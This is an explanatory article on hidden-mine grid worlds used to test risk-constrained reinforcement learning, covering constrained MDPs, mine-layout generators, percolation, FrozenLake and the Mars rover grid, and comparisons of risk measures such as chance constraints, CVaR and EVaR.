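# Grid worlds with hidden mines as tests of risk-constrained reinforcement learning

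## What is a hidden-mine grid world?

A hidden-mine grid world is a small simulated test for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent has to cross a grid of cells, some of which hold mines, from a start to a goal. It should do this as efficiently as it can while keeping its risk of stepping on a mine below a stated limit. Grids suit this kind of test because each run takes very little computation and a random generator can produce as many new arrangements of mines as needed.

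Hidden-mine grid worlds are a family of related tasks, not a single agreed benchmark. Separate groups have built them with different grid sizes, sensors and rules, and call the dangerous cells mines, pits, traps, lava, obstacles or error states. Success rates are therefore hard to compare across papers.

### One grid, one episode

Take a grid of seven rows and five columns, with S for the start, G for the goal and M for a mine:

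```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  M  M  .
S  .  .  .  G
.  .  M  M  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

At each step the agent chooses to move up, down, left or right. With probability 0.2 it slips and moves in a direction picked at random from all four. A move into the outer wall leaves it in place. Reaching the goal earns 12 points, and each move to another cell uses one point of fuel. An episode, meaning one run, ends when the agent reaches the goal or lands on a mine.

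Suppose the agent sets off to the right and lands in the second cell of the middle row. It picks right again, slips, and goes up instead, which puts it directly beside a mine. It picks down and gets back to the middle row. Three more moves to the right take it between the two pairs of mines and onto the goal. That is six moves and 12 points, so the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, is 6. Had the slip come one cell later, the same upward lurch would have ended on a mine with a return of −3. (Many papers also discount: a reward that arrives *t* steps into the episode counts for γ^*t* times its face value, with γ between 0 and 1.)

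Such a problem is formally called a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Here the state is just the agent's cell. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed, such as "head right along the middle row, and return to it after a slip."

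Nearly all of that policy's risk comes from the two cells between the mines. From either cell, two of the four random directions lead onto a mine, so each move there has a 0.2 × ½ = 0.1 chance of landing on one, and the total risk of crossing both cells is about 0.2. A policy that goes around by the top edge needs ten moves instead of four, but its risk is only about 0.06 because it passes next to a mine just once, on the way down to the goal.

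To put a limit on that risk, the designer adds a second signal, the cost: 1 for stepping on a mine and 0 otherwise. The most cost that the designer will allow is the budget, δ. An MDP with a cost and a budget is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In the notation of Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, where τ is an episode, G(τ) its return and G_c(τ) its total cost, the basic problem for a policy π is

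$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_c(\tau)] \le \delta .$$

The agent maximises its average return among the policies whose average cost is within the budget. If hitting a mine ends the episode, the total cost is either 0 or 1, so the average cost equals the probability of hitting a mine. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) proves this for what it calls error states. A budget of δ = 0.1 therefore allows at most one run in ten to end on a mine, which rules out the straight route above but permits the detour. On grids where the episode continues after a hit, the average cost is the average number of hits per run, and a few runs with many hits can raise it as much as many runs with one hit each.

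### Why harm gets its own count

Treating the mine as a large negative reward and having the agent maximise a single total goes wrong on the grid above. The three plans compared below show how. Their risks are rounded, and each plan's fuel is deducted in advance. Staying put means pushing against the left wall, which is treated here as using no fuel and carrying no risk.

| Plan | Moves | Risk | Expected points before any mine penalty |
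|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight through | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 12 − 4 = 5.6 |
| Around the top | 10 | 0.06 | 0.94 × 12 − 10 = 1.28 |

A two-point change in the mine penalty can switch the agent from staying at the start to taking the most dangerous plan on the list. With a penalty of 29 points, going straight is worth 5.6 − 0.2 × 29 = −0.2 and going around is worth about −0.5, so the best plan is never to leave the start. With a penalty of 27, going straight is worth +0.2 and going around is still negative, so the agent runs between the mines with a one-in-five chance of harm.

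No penalty makes the detour the best choice. The detour is worth making only if the penalty is below about 21 points, but it beats the short route only if the penalty is above about 31. The detour would keep the risk under 10%, but a designer who wants that can't get it by tuning the penalty.

Geibel and Wysotzki also accept that a large negative reward will generally keep an optimal policy away from error states, but object that it leaves the size of the remaining risk unknown. They doubt, too, that return and risk belong on one scale. In their example of a chemical plant that may explode, the return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for the return to also account for an explosion that affects human lives. With a risk budget, the designer still has to choose a number, but it is a frequency of harm, which an engineer or a regulator can argue about directly.

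The CMDP also has a loophole, which the same three plans show. The agent can toss a coin at the start, going straight on heads and staying put on tails. Its average return is then 2.8, better than the detour's 1.28, and its average risk is 0.1, which is within the budget even though every trip it makes carries a risk of 0.2. The detour is the best plan only if the designer restricts the choice to deterministic policies, which rule out coin tosses. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm looks for policies of this kind.

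### What "hidden" can mean

So far, the locations of the mines have been known, at least to whoever did the calculations. Papers on these tasks use three quite different arrangements, and "hidden" can describe any of them.

With a known map, a planner receives the positions of the mines, walls, start and goal, along with the slip probabilities, and computes a policy before the agent moves. Only the outcome of the slips is uncertain. If the agent never slipped and a clear path existed, the risk would be zero. Several of the constrained planning methods that Geibel and Wysotzki review need such a model in advance.

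With a learned map, the mines stay in the same places, but the agent doesn't know where they are at first. It finds them by stepping on them over hundreds or thousands of training episodes, until its policy reflects the layout. A low risk at the end of training therefore applies only to that layout. It also excludes the mines the agent hit during training, unless the experimenters counted them. Those hits do no damage in a simulator, but on a real minefield the first one would destroy the agent.

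With a new map, the agent is tested on a layout it never trained on. Moeini and colleagues study a demanding version. They freeze the weights of the agent's neural network after training, move the goals and obstacles, and let the agent adapt only by using the record of what has happened to it so far. They apply the budget to each test episode separately, including the first, so the agent has to stay within it while still learning where the dangers are.

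On a new map, the full state includes the layout as well as the agent's cell. The agent observes only part of this state, so the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent has to act on a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot see. In the grid above, if the agent is told only that four mines lie somewhere among the 33 cells other than start and goal, its initial belief assigns equal probability to each of the 40,920 possible arrangements.

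Any path from start to goal crosses at least three unknown cells, and under that belief the chance that all three are clear is about 67%. Without sensors, an agent's first crossing has at least a one in three chance of hitting a mine, even if the agent never slips. No learning algorithm can therefore keep an agent that always crosses within a risk budget of 0.1. Whether an agent can meet that budget depends on what it can sense or what it can know in advance about where mines tend to lie.

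Authors often don't make clear which arrangement they used. *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) runs one comparison on 50 random mine layouts but does not state whether the agent receives the mine positions as input or is trained afresh on each layout. The same violation rate could therefore reflect good planning with known mine positions, memory of past explosions, or an ability to handle unfamiliar layouts.

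### Where these tasks came from

AI teaching used grids with hidden hazards before risk-constrained learning did. The encyclopedia article *Wumpus world* credits the task of that name to the computer scientist Michael Genesereth and traces its inspiration to the 1972 video game *Hunt the Wumpus*. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* made the task a standard example. The agent explores a 4 × 4 cave that contains a monster, bottomless pits and a piece of gold. It earns 1,000 points for bringing the gold back to the start and loses one point per move. The pits are invisible, but the agent feels a breeze in any cell next to one.

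A course assignment from Simon Fraser University simplifies this to a 3 × 3 grid without the monster, in which every cell holds a pit with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The agent starts in a corner with two neighbouring cells. If it feels no breeze, both neighbours are safe. If it feels one, at least one neighbour holds a pit, and the agent's belief that any given neighbour does rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.56. Minesweeper requires the same kind of inference, but from numbers instead of breezes. In both games the player knows the rules, whereas a reinforcement learner usually has to learn what a sensor reading implies.

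The learning version descends from a military simulation that Alan Schultz developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, in which an autonomous underwater vehicle must get through a minefield to a target before its fuel runs out. Gordon and Subramanian (1997) describe it in detail in *A Cognitive Model of Learning to Navigate*. Each episode begins with the target and the mines in new random places, so this was a new-map task from the start. The mines may sit still, drift or seek the vehicle. The vehicle's sonar has seven segments, which together cover a short-range, 90-degree field of view ahead. Other sensors give the range and bearing of the target and the remaining fuel. Because the sensor readings cannot always identify the true state, Gordon and Subramanian classify the task as a POMDP.

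With 25 slightly drifting mines, reinforcement learning from scratch never got above a 3% success rate, even after more than 10,000 training episodes. Gordon and Subramanian blame the feedback. An episode can last 200 steps and yields only one binary result at the end, so it is hard to work out which moves mattered. The learner reached 100% when they split the problem into avoiding mines and heading for the target, reduced the sensor values to three coarse ranges, and supplied a correct but incomplete policy. Some of their human subjects, who already divided the problem in much the same way, became proficient after only a few episodes.

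Ah-Hwee Tan's group in Singapore has for years used a very similar minefield to test a family of neural networks named FALCON (fusion architecture for learning, cognition, and navigation). *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (2019) dates the first of these networks to a 2004 paper by Tan. *Integrating temporal difference methods and self-organizing neural networks for reinforcement learning* (Tan, Lu and Xiao, 2008) extended the design to handle delayed rewards, and found that it reached stable performance on the minefield much faster than standard gradient-based learners. *Self-organizing neural networks integrating domain knowledge and reinforcement learning* (Teng, Tan and Zurada, 2015) uses the same task with networks that start with some knowledge of the domain.

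*Probabilistic Guided Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Self-Organizing Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of the rules. It takes its simulator from the 2008 paper and does not cite the naval work, so the link between the two minefields is their close resemblance. The 2018 minefield is a proper grid of 16 by 16 cells with 10 randomly placed mines. The vehicle has five sonars covering the 180 degrees ahead, each returning 1/*d* for an obstacle at distance *d*, and it also receives the bearing of the target. It chooses among five moves and has 30 steps to reach the target. All seven exploration strategies compared in the paper reached around 90% success after 1,000 trials, and they differed mainly in how fast they got there. The simulator generates a map for each experimental run and keeps the mines fixed during each trial, but the paper does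 not make clear whether they move between trials, so the 90% may not reflect performance on unfamiliar maps.

The success rate also doesn't measure safety, because it doesn't distinguish hitting a mine from running out of time. Both earn a final reward of 0. The naval task likewise treats its two kinds of failure alike. As these papers describe them, neither minefield task has a separate cost or a budget.

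## How are mine layouts generated, and what makes one hard?

Before an episode starts, a layout generator, usually a short random program, places the mines. Its rules strongly affect how hard the task is, so two agents tested with different generators may both reach the goal in 90% of runs even though one faced a much harder task.

### Ways of placing the mines

The simplest generator leaves the start and the goal empty and puts a mine in each remaining cell with a fixed probability, independently of the other cells, so the number of mines varies between layouts. On an 8 × 8 grid with a probability of 0.2, the 62 available cells hold 12.4 mines on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so some layouts have twice as many mines as others.

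A generator can also fix the number of mines, by shuffling the list of cells and placing mines in the first few. The 16 by 16 minefield of Wang and colleagues always has 10. Layouts then differ less in difficulty, but the cells are no longer independent, so when the mines are hidden, what the agent finds in one cell changes the odds for the others. In the earlier example with four mines among 33 cells, each cell has a 4/33 chance of holding a mine, or 12.1%. Once the agent has found one mine, the chance for every other cell drops to 3/32, or 9.4%. With independent placement, the chance would stay the same.

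Di Castro and colleagues make the mines thin out from left to right. If *x* is the column, counted from 0 at the left edge to *x*_max at the right, then

$$P(\text{mine in column } x) = p_{mine}\,\frac{x_{max}-x}{x_{max}},$$

typically with *p*_mine = 0.2. One cell in five holds a mine in the leftmost column, and none does in the rightmost. The grid has 500 cells and about 50 mines. The start is in the upper left corner and the goal in the lower left, so the shortest route runs straight down the most dangerous column.

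Some generators also check that a map can be solved. FrozenLake is a small task in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test problems for reinforcement learning. The player crosses a frozen lake from one corner to the opposite one, and the mines are holes in the ice. According to the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* documentation, a random map is 8 × 8 with 80% of its tiles frozen, and it always has a path to the goal. To guarantee this, the code draws each tile independently, searches for a path, and discards the whole map and starts again if there is none.

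### How often is there a way through?

Physicists have studied this question for decades as site percolation. They fill the cells of a large square lattice at random and ask whether the filled cells, joined side to side, connect one edge to the opposite edge. In a mine grid, the filled cells are the ones without mines.

On a very large grid, a clear crossing almost certainly exists if more than about 59.3% of cells are free, and almost certainly doesn't if fewer are. *Efficient Monte Carlo algorithm and high-precision results for percolation* puts this critical density at 0.59274621. Mines can therefore fill up to about 40.7% of the grid before clear crossings disappear. This limit is below one half because the agent moves only up, down, left and right, so mines that touch only at their corners can block it.

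At a density of 0.2, 80% of cells are free, which is far above the threshold. The sloping grid has at least that share of free cells everywhere. An agent that has the map will therefore usually find a route without mines.

On small grids, the chance of a clear path rises gradually with the share of free cells. A 2 × 2 grid has a clear path from top to bottom if at least one of its two columns is free, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*²)² when each cell is free with probability *p*. That is 29% at *p* = 0.4, well below the threshold, and only 87% at *p* = 0.8. Shchur's *Incipient Spanning Clusters in Square and Cubic Percolation* plots the same effect for lattices from 10 to 200 cells wide, and the curve gets steeper as the lattice grows. It uses a related model where the links between cells are open or closed instead of the cells themselves. At the threshold, the chance of a crossing also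 depends on the ratio of the rectangle's sides.

The grids in these tests are small enough that the chance of a crossing can be computed exactly, without relying on the threshold. *Exact percolation probabilities for a square lattice* (Akhunzhanov, Eserkepov and Tarasevich, 2022) derives exact formulas for this chance on squares up to 17 × 17 by accounting for every combination of filled and empty cells. *Exact Percolation Probability on the Square Lattice* (2021) presents an algorithm for the same quantity.

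These formulas cover crossings that can begin and end anywhere on the two edges, but the agent has the slightly harder task of getting from one particular cell to another. Designers often put those cells in corners, which have only two neighbours each. At a mine density of 0.2, both neighbours of a given corner hold mines in 4% of layouts, so the start or the goal is boxed in in about 8%. Including layouts where either one is enclosed in a pocket of two or three free cells raises the figure to 12%. A bigger grid doesn't lower these figures, because they depend only on the few cells around each corner.

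FrozenLake's rejection step removes these maps, which lowers the chance that a given tile next to the start is a hole from 20% to about 16%. It also means that if the agent finds a hole on one side of the start, the other neighbour must be frozen. A learner that trains on many such maps could pick up this regularity, which is an artefact of the generator rather than a property of real ice.

Di Castro and colleagues describe no such check. On their grid, mines fill both neighbours of the start or both neighbours of the goal in 7 to 8% of layouts. They describe a mine as a penalty for each step onto it, not as the end of the episode, so an agent can still reach the goal in these layouts, but only by hitting at least one mine.

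### A clear path can still be a risky one

A path check ignores slipping. FrozenLake's standard 4 × 4 map, with H for a hole, shows how much this can matter:

```
S  .  .  .
.  H  .  H
.  .  .  H
H  .  .  G
```

The map has several clear paths, but by default the player moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and slips to each side a third of the time. A good policy uses the walls to avoid holes. In the cell below the start, for example, it pushes left against the edge, so the player can only stay, go up or go down, and cannot slip into the hole on the right.

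With no time limit, the policy most likely to reach the goal has a success probability of exactly 14/17, and otherwise the player falls into a hole. All of that risk comes from the cell between the two holes in the second row, where even the best action has a one in three chance of ending in a hole. The player never needs to enter that cell, but can slip into it from the cell below.

An agent that keeps trying until it reaches the goal or falls in has at least a 17.6% risk of falling in, even though the map easily passes the path check. To meet a risk budget of 0.1, the agent would have to avoid crossing in about 43% of runs and stay in the top row, where it can push against the wall forever without danger.

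The standard rewards hide this because only reaching the goal earns 1, while falling into a hole and running out of time both earn 0. The current version lets the user change these rewards and the slip probability. An older version documented by the Farama Foundation only let the user turn slipping on or off.

### When does a detour pay?

The sloping grid seems to offer the choice a test of caution needs, between a short route through the mines and a long one through safer ground, but whether it does depends on the grid's shape. Di Castro and colleagues give the size as "20 × 25" without saying which number is the number of rows.

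An agent that never slips and knows the density of mines but not their locations can walk straight down the left column, or it can detour along the top row, down the last column, which has no mines, and back along the bottom row. In a grid with 25 rows and 20 columns, the straight route passes through 23 cells between start and goal, each with a 0.2 chance of a mine, for an average of 4.6 mines. The detour averages 1.8 mines along the top row and 1.8 along the bottom row, or 3.6 in all. With 20 rows and 25 columns, the straight route averages 3.6 mines and the detour 4.6.

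| Grid | Route | Moves | Mines met on average | Chance of meeting none | Value of 1 point at the goal, discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 rows, 20 columns | Straight | 24 | 4.6 | 0.6% | 0.080 |
| 25 rows, 20 columns | Longest detour | 62 | 3.6 | 2.1% | 0.0015 |
| 20 rows, 25 columns | Straight | 19 | 3.6 | 1.8% | 0.135 |
| 20 rows, 25 columns | Longest detour | 67 | 4.6 | 0.7% | 0.0009 |

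On the wide grid, the detour is both longer and more dangerous. On the tall grid it is safer, but only if the agent reaches at least column 15 before turning down. If it turns down at column 10, about halfway across, it meets 5.0 mines on average, which is worse than going straight. A learner that starts from the straight route and tries small changes towards the safer one would find that each change raises its risk.

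The discount makes things worse. Di Castro and colleagues use 0.9, and on the tall grid the detour cuts the value of the goal from 0.080 to 0.0015 of its face value. Mines are discounted too, which favours any route that puts them off. To see which effect wins, let *R* be the reward at the goal and *m* the penalty for each mine. On the tall grid the expected returns are:

| Plan | No discount | Discount 0.9 |
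|---|---|---|
| Never set off | 0 | 0 |
| Straight | *R* − 4.6*m* | 0.080*R* − 1.64*m* |
| Longest detour | *R* − 3.6*m* | 0.0015*R* − 0.99*m* |

Without discounting, the detour is the best of the three plans for any mine penalty up to 28% of the goal reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is never the best. Going straight is best if the penalty is below about 5% of the goal reward, and staying at the start is best above that. The detour becomes better than going straight only at about 12%, and by then both routes lose points on average.

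A separate limit on harm doesn't make the detour the better choice either. Suppose the agent may hit at most four mines per run on average. Going straight in 87% of runs and staying at the start in the rest meets this limit and yields an average of 0.069*R* from the goal. The detour also meets the limit but yields only 0.0015*R*.

Whether caution can be worthwhile therefore depends on the grid's geometry and the discount factor, whatever the learning algorithm. An agent that rushes through the mines on the sloping grid, or never leaves the start, may be following the optimal policy for the problem as designed.

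By contrast, an agent with a map can usually avoid individual mines near the left edge with a few extra moves at these densities, so it has little reason to go to the far side. The slope therefore matters mostly to an agent that cannot see the mines.

### One map, many papers

Other researchers skip the generator and reuse a hand-drawn map. The best-known example in constrained reinforcement learning is the Mars rover grid, which Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, call a crude abstraction of rovers exploring the surface of Mars. The dangerous cells represent steep slopes. A short route to the destination crosses them, and a longer one avoids them. The rover returns to the start after each arrival, and the budget limits how often it may step on a slope, averaged over all its moves. The best policy mixes the two routes at random, for the same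 reason that a coin toss was better than the detour in the first CMDP example above.

Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, list three earlier papers that used the Mars rover task, including Zheng and Ratliff's. Provodin, Gajane and colleagues run the task on a 4 × 4 grid with a budget of 0.2 and an 8 × 8 grid with a budget of 0.1. Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use both grid sizes again.

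Fixed maps make results from different papers easier to compare. Because the map is small and known to the researchers, they can also compute the best possible policy by linear programming and measure how far each algorithm falls short of it. Fixed maps suit the purpose of these papers, which is to study how fast an agent can learn one unfamiliar place and how much harm it does while learning.

The drawback is that researchers can tune a method to the map. In the 2022 experiments, one algorithm alternates between random exploration and its current best policy, and Provodin and colleagues set the exploration phase to 20 steps on the 4 × 4 grid and 1,000 steps on the 8 × 8 grid. They also lowered another algorithm's learning rate from 0.2 to 0.0035. If two sizes of the same simple task need such different settings, good results on either are weak evidence that the method would work on a third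 map without further tuning. Averaging the 4 × 4 results over 100 runs doesn't solve this, because every run uses the same map. It only evens out luck in the slips and in the agent's random choices.

The 2024 paper has a related limitation. Its main theorem bounds the average loss over problems drawn at random from a known distribution, but the paper notes that its test grids are fixed and don't come from that distribution. It conjectures that the same bound holds for fixed problems too.

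In *Threshold UCT*, Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) generated 128 small maps and 64 large ones so that no particular topology would favour one algorithm over another.

### What makes a layout hard

The arrangement of the mines can matter as much as their density. Eight mines in a row across an 8 × 8 grid block every route from one side to the other at a density of only 12.5%, while eight mines scattered at random usually leave plenty of routes. None of the generators with a published formula has a setting for clustering, so mines clump only by chance or thin out gradually, as on the sloping grid. A test can also vary where mines tend to lie, as the SafeDarkRoom task of Moeini and colleagues does by shifting them from the centre to the edge. Some training methods choose layouts deliberately instead of drawing them at random.

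When slips are rare, the risk from them is roughly proportional to the slip probability times the number of mines beside the route.

Lethality, the chance that stepping on a mine does any harm, can determine whether an agent must avoid mines or only limit how many it steps on. In one of the tasks of Kurečka and colleagues, a trap destroys the agent only with a set probability. On the small maps this probability is 0.2 or 0.5 and the loosest risk budget is 0.35, so at 0.5 a single deliberate step onto a trap exceeds every budget. On the large maps the probability is 0.02 and the loosest budget is 0.3, so an agent could walk over 17 traps and still be within its limit.

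Longer routes make a layout harder because risk accumulates with each move. If each move carries a 1% risk, the total risk is 21% over 24 moves and 46% over 62, so a 62-move detour is safer than a 24-move route only if it cuts the risk per move by more than 60%. Longer routes also make it harder to learn which moves mattered. Pierré's *Frozenlake benchmark* tests several map sizes with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each cell.

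Papers differ in which of these settings they report:

| Setting | Di Castro and colleagues | FrozenLake, default settings | Mars rover grid | Kurečka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine density | 0.2 at the left edge, falling to 0 | 0.2 on random maps | Fixed by the drawing | Not in the paper |
| Arrangement | Linear slope | Independent, with a guaranteed path | Fixed by the drawing | "Varying", no figure |
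| Slip probability | A symbol without a value | 2/3 | "Small" | 0 or 0.2 |
| Effect of a mine | Penalty of unstated size | Ends the episode | Adds to the cost | Harm with probability 0.02, 0.2 or 0.5 |
| Grid size | 20 × 25, orientation unclear | 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 | 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 | 6 × 6 or 25 × 25 |

Some of the gaps are easy to fill. Kurečka and colleagues supply their generator and the finished maps with the paper, so anyone can count the traps, and Provodin and colleagues have published their code. The missing values for the sloping grid's mine penalty and goal reward matter more, because without them a reader can't tell whether an agent without a map should cross that grid.

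## Which kind of risk should the constraint limit?

The budget in a CMDP limits the average cost. Suppose that mines damage the vehicle without ending the episode. Policy A hits one mine in 10% of its episodes, policy B hits five mines in 2% of its episodes, and neither hits any otherwise. Both average 0.1 hits per episode, so any budget on the average that allows one policy also allows the other.

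Owners need different limits depending on the consequences of a hit. An owner who pays for repairs by the hit has no reason to prefer either policy. If the vehicle spends a week in the workshop whether it takes one hit or several, B is better because it sends the vehicle there a fifth as often. If the vehicle can survive one hit but not five, A is better.

### Four limits, two policies

Write *C* for the total cost of an episode, here the number of mines hit. The limit used so far is on the expected cost:

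$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d .$$

A chance constraint limits how often the cost may exceed a threshold. Leaving out discounting, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives it, for a threshold *d* and an allowed violation probability δ, as

$$P(C \le d) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

A exceeds a threshold of zero hits in 10% of episodes, and B does in 2%. If the threshold is one hit, A never exceeds it but B still does in 2% of episodes, so their ranking reverses.

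Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use the form

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where *F*_C⁻¹(*u*) is the cost that a share *u* of episodes stays within. In A's worst 5% of episodes, every one contains a single hit, so the CVaR is 1. B's worst 5% consists of 2% with five hits and 3% with none, which averages to 2. The integral matters when costs are whole numbers. A common shortcut is to average all episodes at or above the 95th percentile, but B's 95th percentile is zero hits, so the shortcut would average every episode and put B's CVaR at 0.1. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed learning algorithms for both chance constraints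 and CVaR limits.

Deviation risk starts from the return instead of a separate cost. Di Castro and colleagues define it as

$$R = \mathbb{E}[f(B - J)] ,$$

where *B* is the return (nothing to do with policy B), *J* is its mean, and *f* is a function that the designer chooses. Their grid tests use three one-sided functions, which count only returns below the mean: the square of the shortfall, its absolute value and its square root. To apply these to the two policies, let each hit take one point off the return and let nothing else vary. Both means are then −0.1. A falls 0.9 short of its mean in 10% of episodes, and B falls 4.9 short in 2%.

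| Measure of risk | Policy A | Policy B | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.1 | 0.1 | Equal |
| Chance of any hit | 10% | 2% | B |
| Chance of more than one hit | 0 | 2% | A |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 2 | A |
| Deviation, squared | 0.081 | 0.480 | A |
| Deviation, absolute | 0.090 | 0.098 | A |
| Deviation, square root | 0.095 | 0.044 | B |

Squaring makes a few large losses outweigh many small ones, and the square root does the opposite. As the power approaches zero, the deviation risk approaches the probability of falling short, which is 10% for A and 2% for B.

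This choice matters much less if a mine ends the episode, because the expected cost is then the probability of a hit, *p*, and the CVaR is *p*/α, or 1 if *p* is larger than α. Limiting the CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes to 0.5 is therefore the same as limiting the probability of a hit to 5%. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), which builds constraints from a family of measures that includes CVaR, has a similar problem in its navigation task. The constrained quantity there is always 0 or 1, whereas a robot's speed can exceed a limit by a little or a lot.

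### What a limit on the average leaves open

Limiting the average number of hits also limits the chance of harm, because the average can't be smaller than the share of episodes with a hit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to set its constraint. In an episode with *T* + 1 states, it scores each unsafe state 1 − δ/(*T* + 1) and each safe state −δ/(*T* + 1), and requires the average total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this is the same as requiring that the average number of unsafe states be at most δ, so the probability of entering an unsafe state is also at most δ. With a discount factor γ just below 1, that probability can exceed δ by an amount of order δ*T*(1 − γ).

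The reverse doesn't hold. Policy B has only a 2% chance of any hit, but a limit of 0.02 on the average would reject it because its average is 0.1. Limiting the average instead of the chance is safe, but it can rule out policies that an owner would accept.

The average also doesn't show how bad the worst episodes are. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with a cost of zero in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average of 10 is well within a budget of 25, yet its worst tenth averages 100. They measured the worst tenth for five standard algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with continuous movement, and found average costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Eight of their nine results also exceeded the budget on average, so only the ninth shows an acceptable average hiding a bad tail. In that result, an algorithm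 called constrained policy optimization averaged 19, within the budget of 25, while its worst tenth averaged 139.

Chance constraints have a different weakness. Once an agent under a "no hits" limit has hit one mine, the constraint gives it no reason to avoid the others. The agent may even lower its average cost by failing on purpose. In an example from *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), one action has a cost of 0 but is always unsafe, and the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the designer requires safety in at least a quarter of runs, the optimal policy takes the unsafe action in half of them. That halves the average cost, although every safe run still has a cost of 1. The paper's remedy, optimising only over safe runs, stopped the deliberate failures in its numerical tests. It also makes the problem harder, because the best action then depends on what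 has happened so far as well as on the current state.

### Coherent risk measures

Financial mathematicians call a measure of risk coherent if it satisfies four axioms, which Philippe Artzner and three co-authors published in 1999. Here ρ is the measure, and *Z* and *W* are uncertain costs.

| Axiom | In symbols | On a mine grid |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If *Z* ≤ *W* in every outcome, then ρ(*Z*) ≤ ρ(*W*) | A policy that never does more harm than another is not riskier |
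| Translation invariance | ρ(*Z* + *a*) = ρ(*Z*) + *a* | One extra hit that is certain to happen adds exactly one to the risk |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λ*Z*) = λρ(*Z*) for λ ≥ 0 | Doubling the cost of every hit doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | ρ(*Z* + *W*) ≤ ρ(*Z*) + ρ(*W*) | Two crossings together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |

Di Castro and colleagues list convexity in place of subadditivity. For a measure with positive homogeneity, the two amount to the same thing.

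Expected cost and CVaR satisfy all four axioms. Value at risk, the cost that all but a fraction α of episodes stay within, breaks one of them, which *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) identifies as subadditivity. A chance constraint fixes a cost and limits the fraction of episodes that exceed it, which is equivalent to fixing the fraction and limiting value at risk.

Suppose each of two vehicles has an independent 4% chance of hitting one mine. At the 5% level, each has a value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one of them hits a mine is 7.8%, so the pair has a value at risk of 1, which is more than the sum of the individual values. CVaR is 0.8 for each vehicle and 1.03 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 1.6. A chance constraint may still be the right limit for an owner with one vehicle and one crossing to make. The problem arises when someone approves each vehicle in a fleet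 separately and assumes that the fleet is then safe.

Measures also differ in how much caution they demand. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) orders four of them from least to most cautious: the mean, CVaR, entropic value at risk (EVaR) and the worst case. EVaR is the tightest upper bound on CVaR that exponential averages of the cost can provide:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf_{t>0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tC}]}{\alpha} .$$

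At the 5% level, the four values are 0.1, 2, about 4.3 and 5 for policy B, and 0.1, 1, 1 and 1 for policy A. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists EVaR as a coherent risk measure.

Deviation risk is never coherent, whatever function the designer picks. Coherence requires translation invariance, which means that adding ten points to every return must shift the risk by ten. But this raises both *B* and *J* by ten, so *B* − *J* and the risk stay the same. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, treat deviations as a separate class, measures of variability, with its own axioms. These measures describe how much the return varies, so the designer needs something else to keep the return high.

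### The case for non-standard risk functions

Di Castro and colleagues argue that coherent measures are too narrow for practical use and too laborious to optimise. As an example of the second problem, they cite *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015), which Mannor also co-wrote. That paper treats a coherent risk as an average over reweighted outcomes, and finding the weights requires solving a separate optimisation problem, which can differ between measures. Their 2019 method is meant to accept almost any function *f*.

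The agent should maximise *J* while keeping *R* at or below a limit *D*. Di Castro and colleagues replace this hard limit with a penalty:

$$\eta = J - \lambda\, g(R - D), \qquad g(x) = \max(0, x)^2 .$$

The penalty is zero while the risk is within the limit, and beyond it equals the weight λ times the square of the excess. The solution approaches that of the constrained problem only as λ grows. In the grid tests, λ is 10 and the limit *D* is 0.1. An agent whose risk is 0.2 loses 10 × (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.1 points, so it is better off breaking the limit by this much whenever doing so gains it more than 0.1 points.

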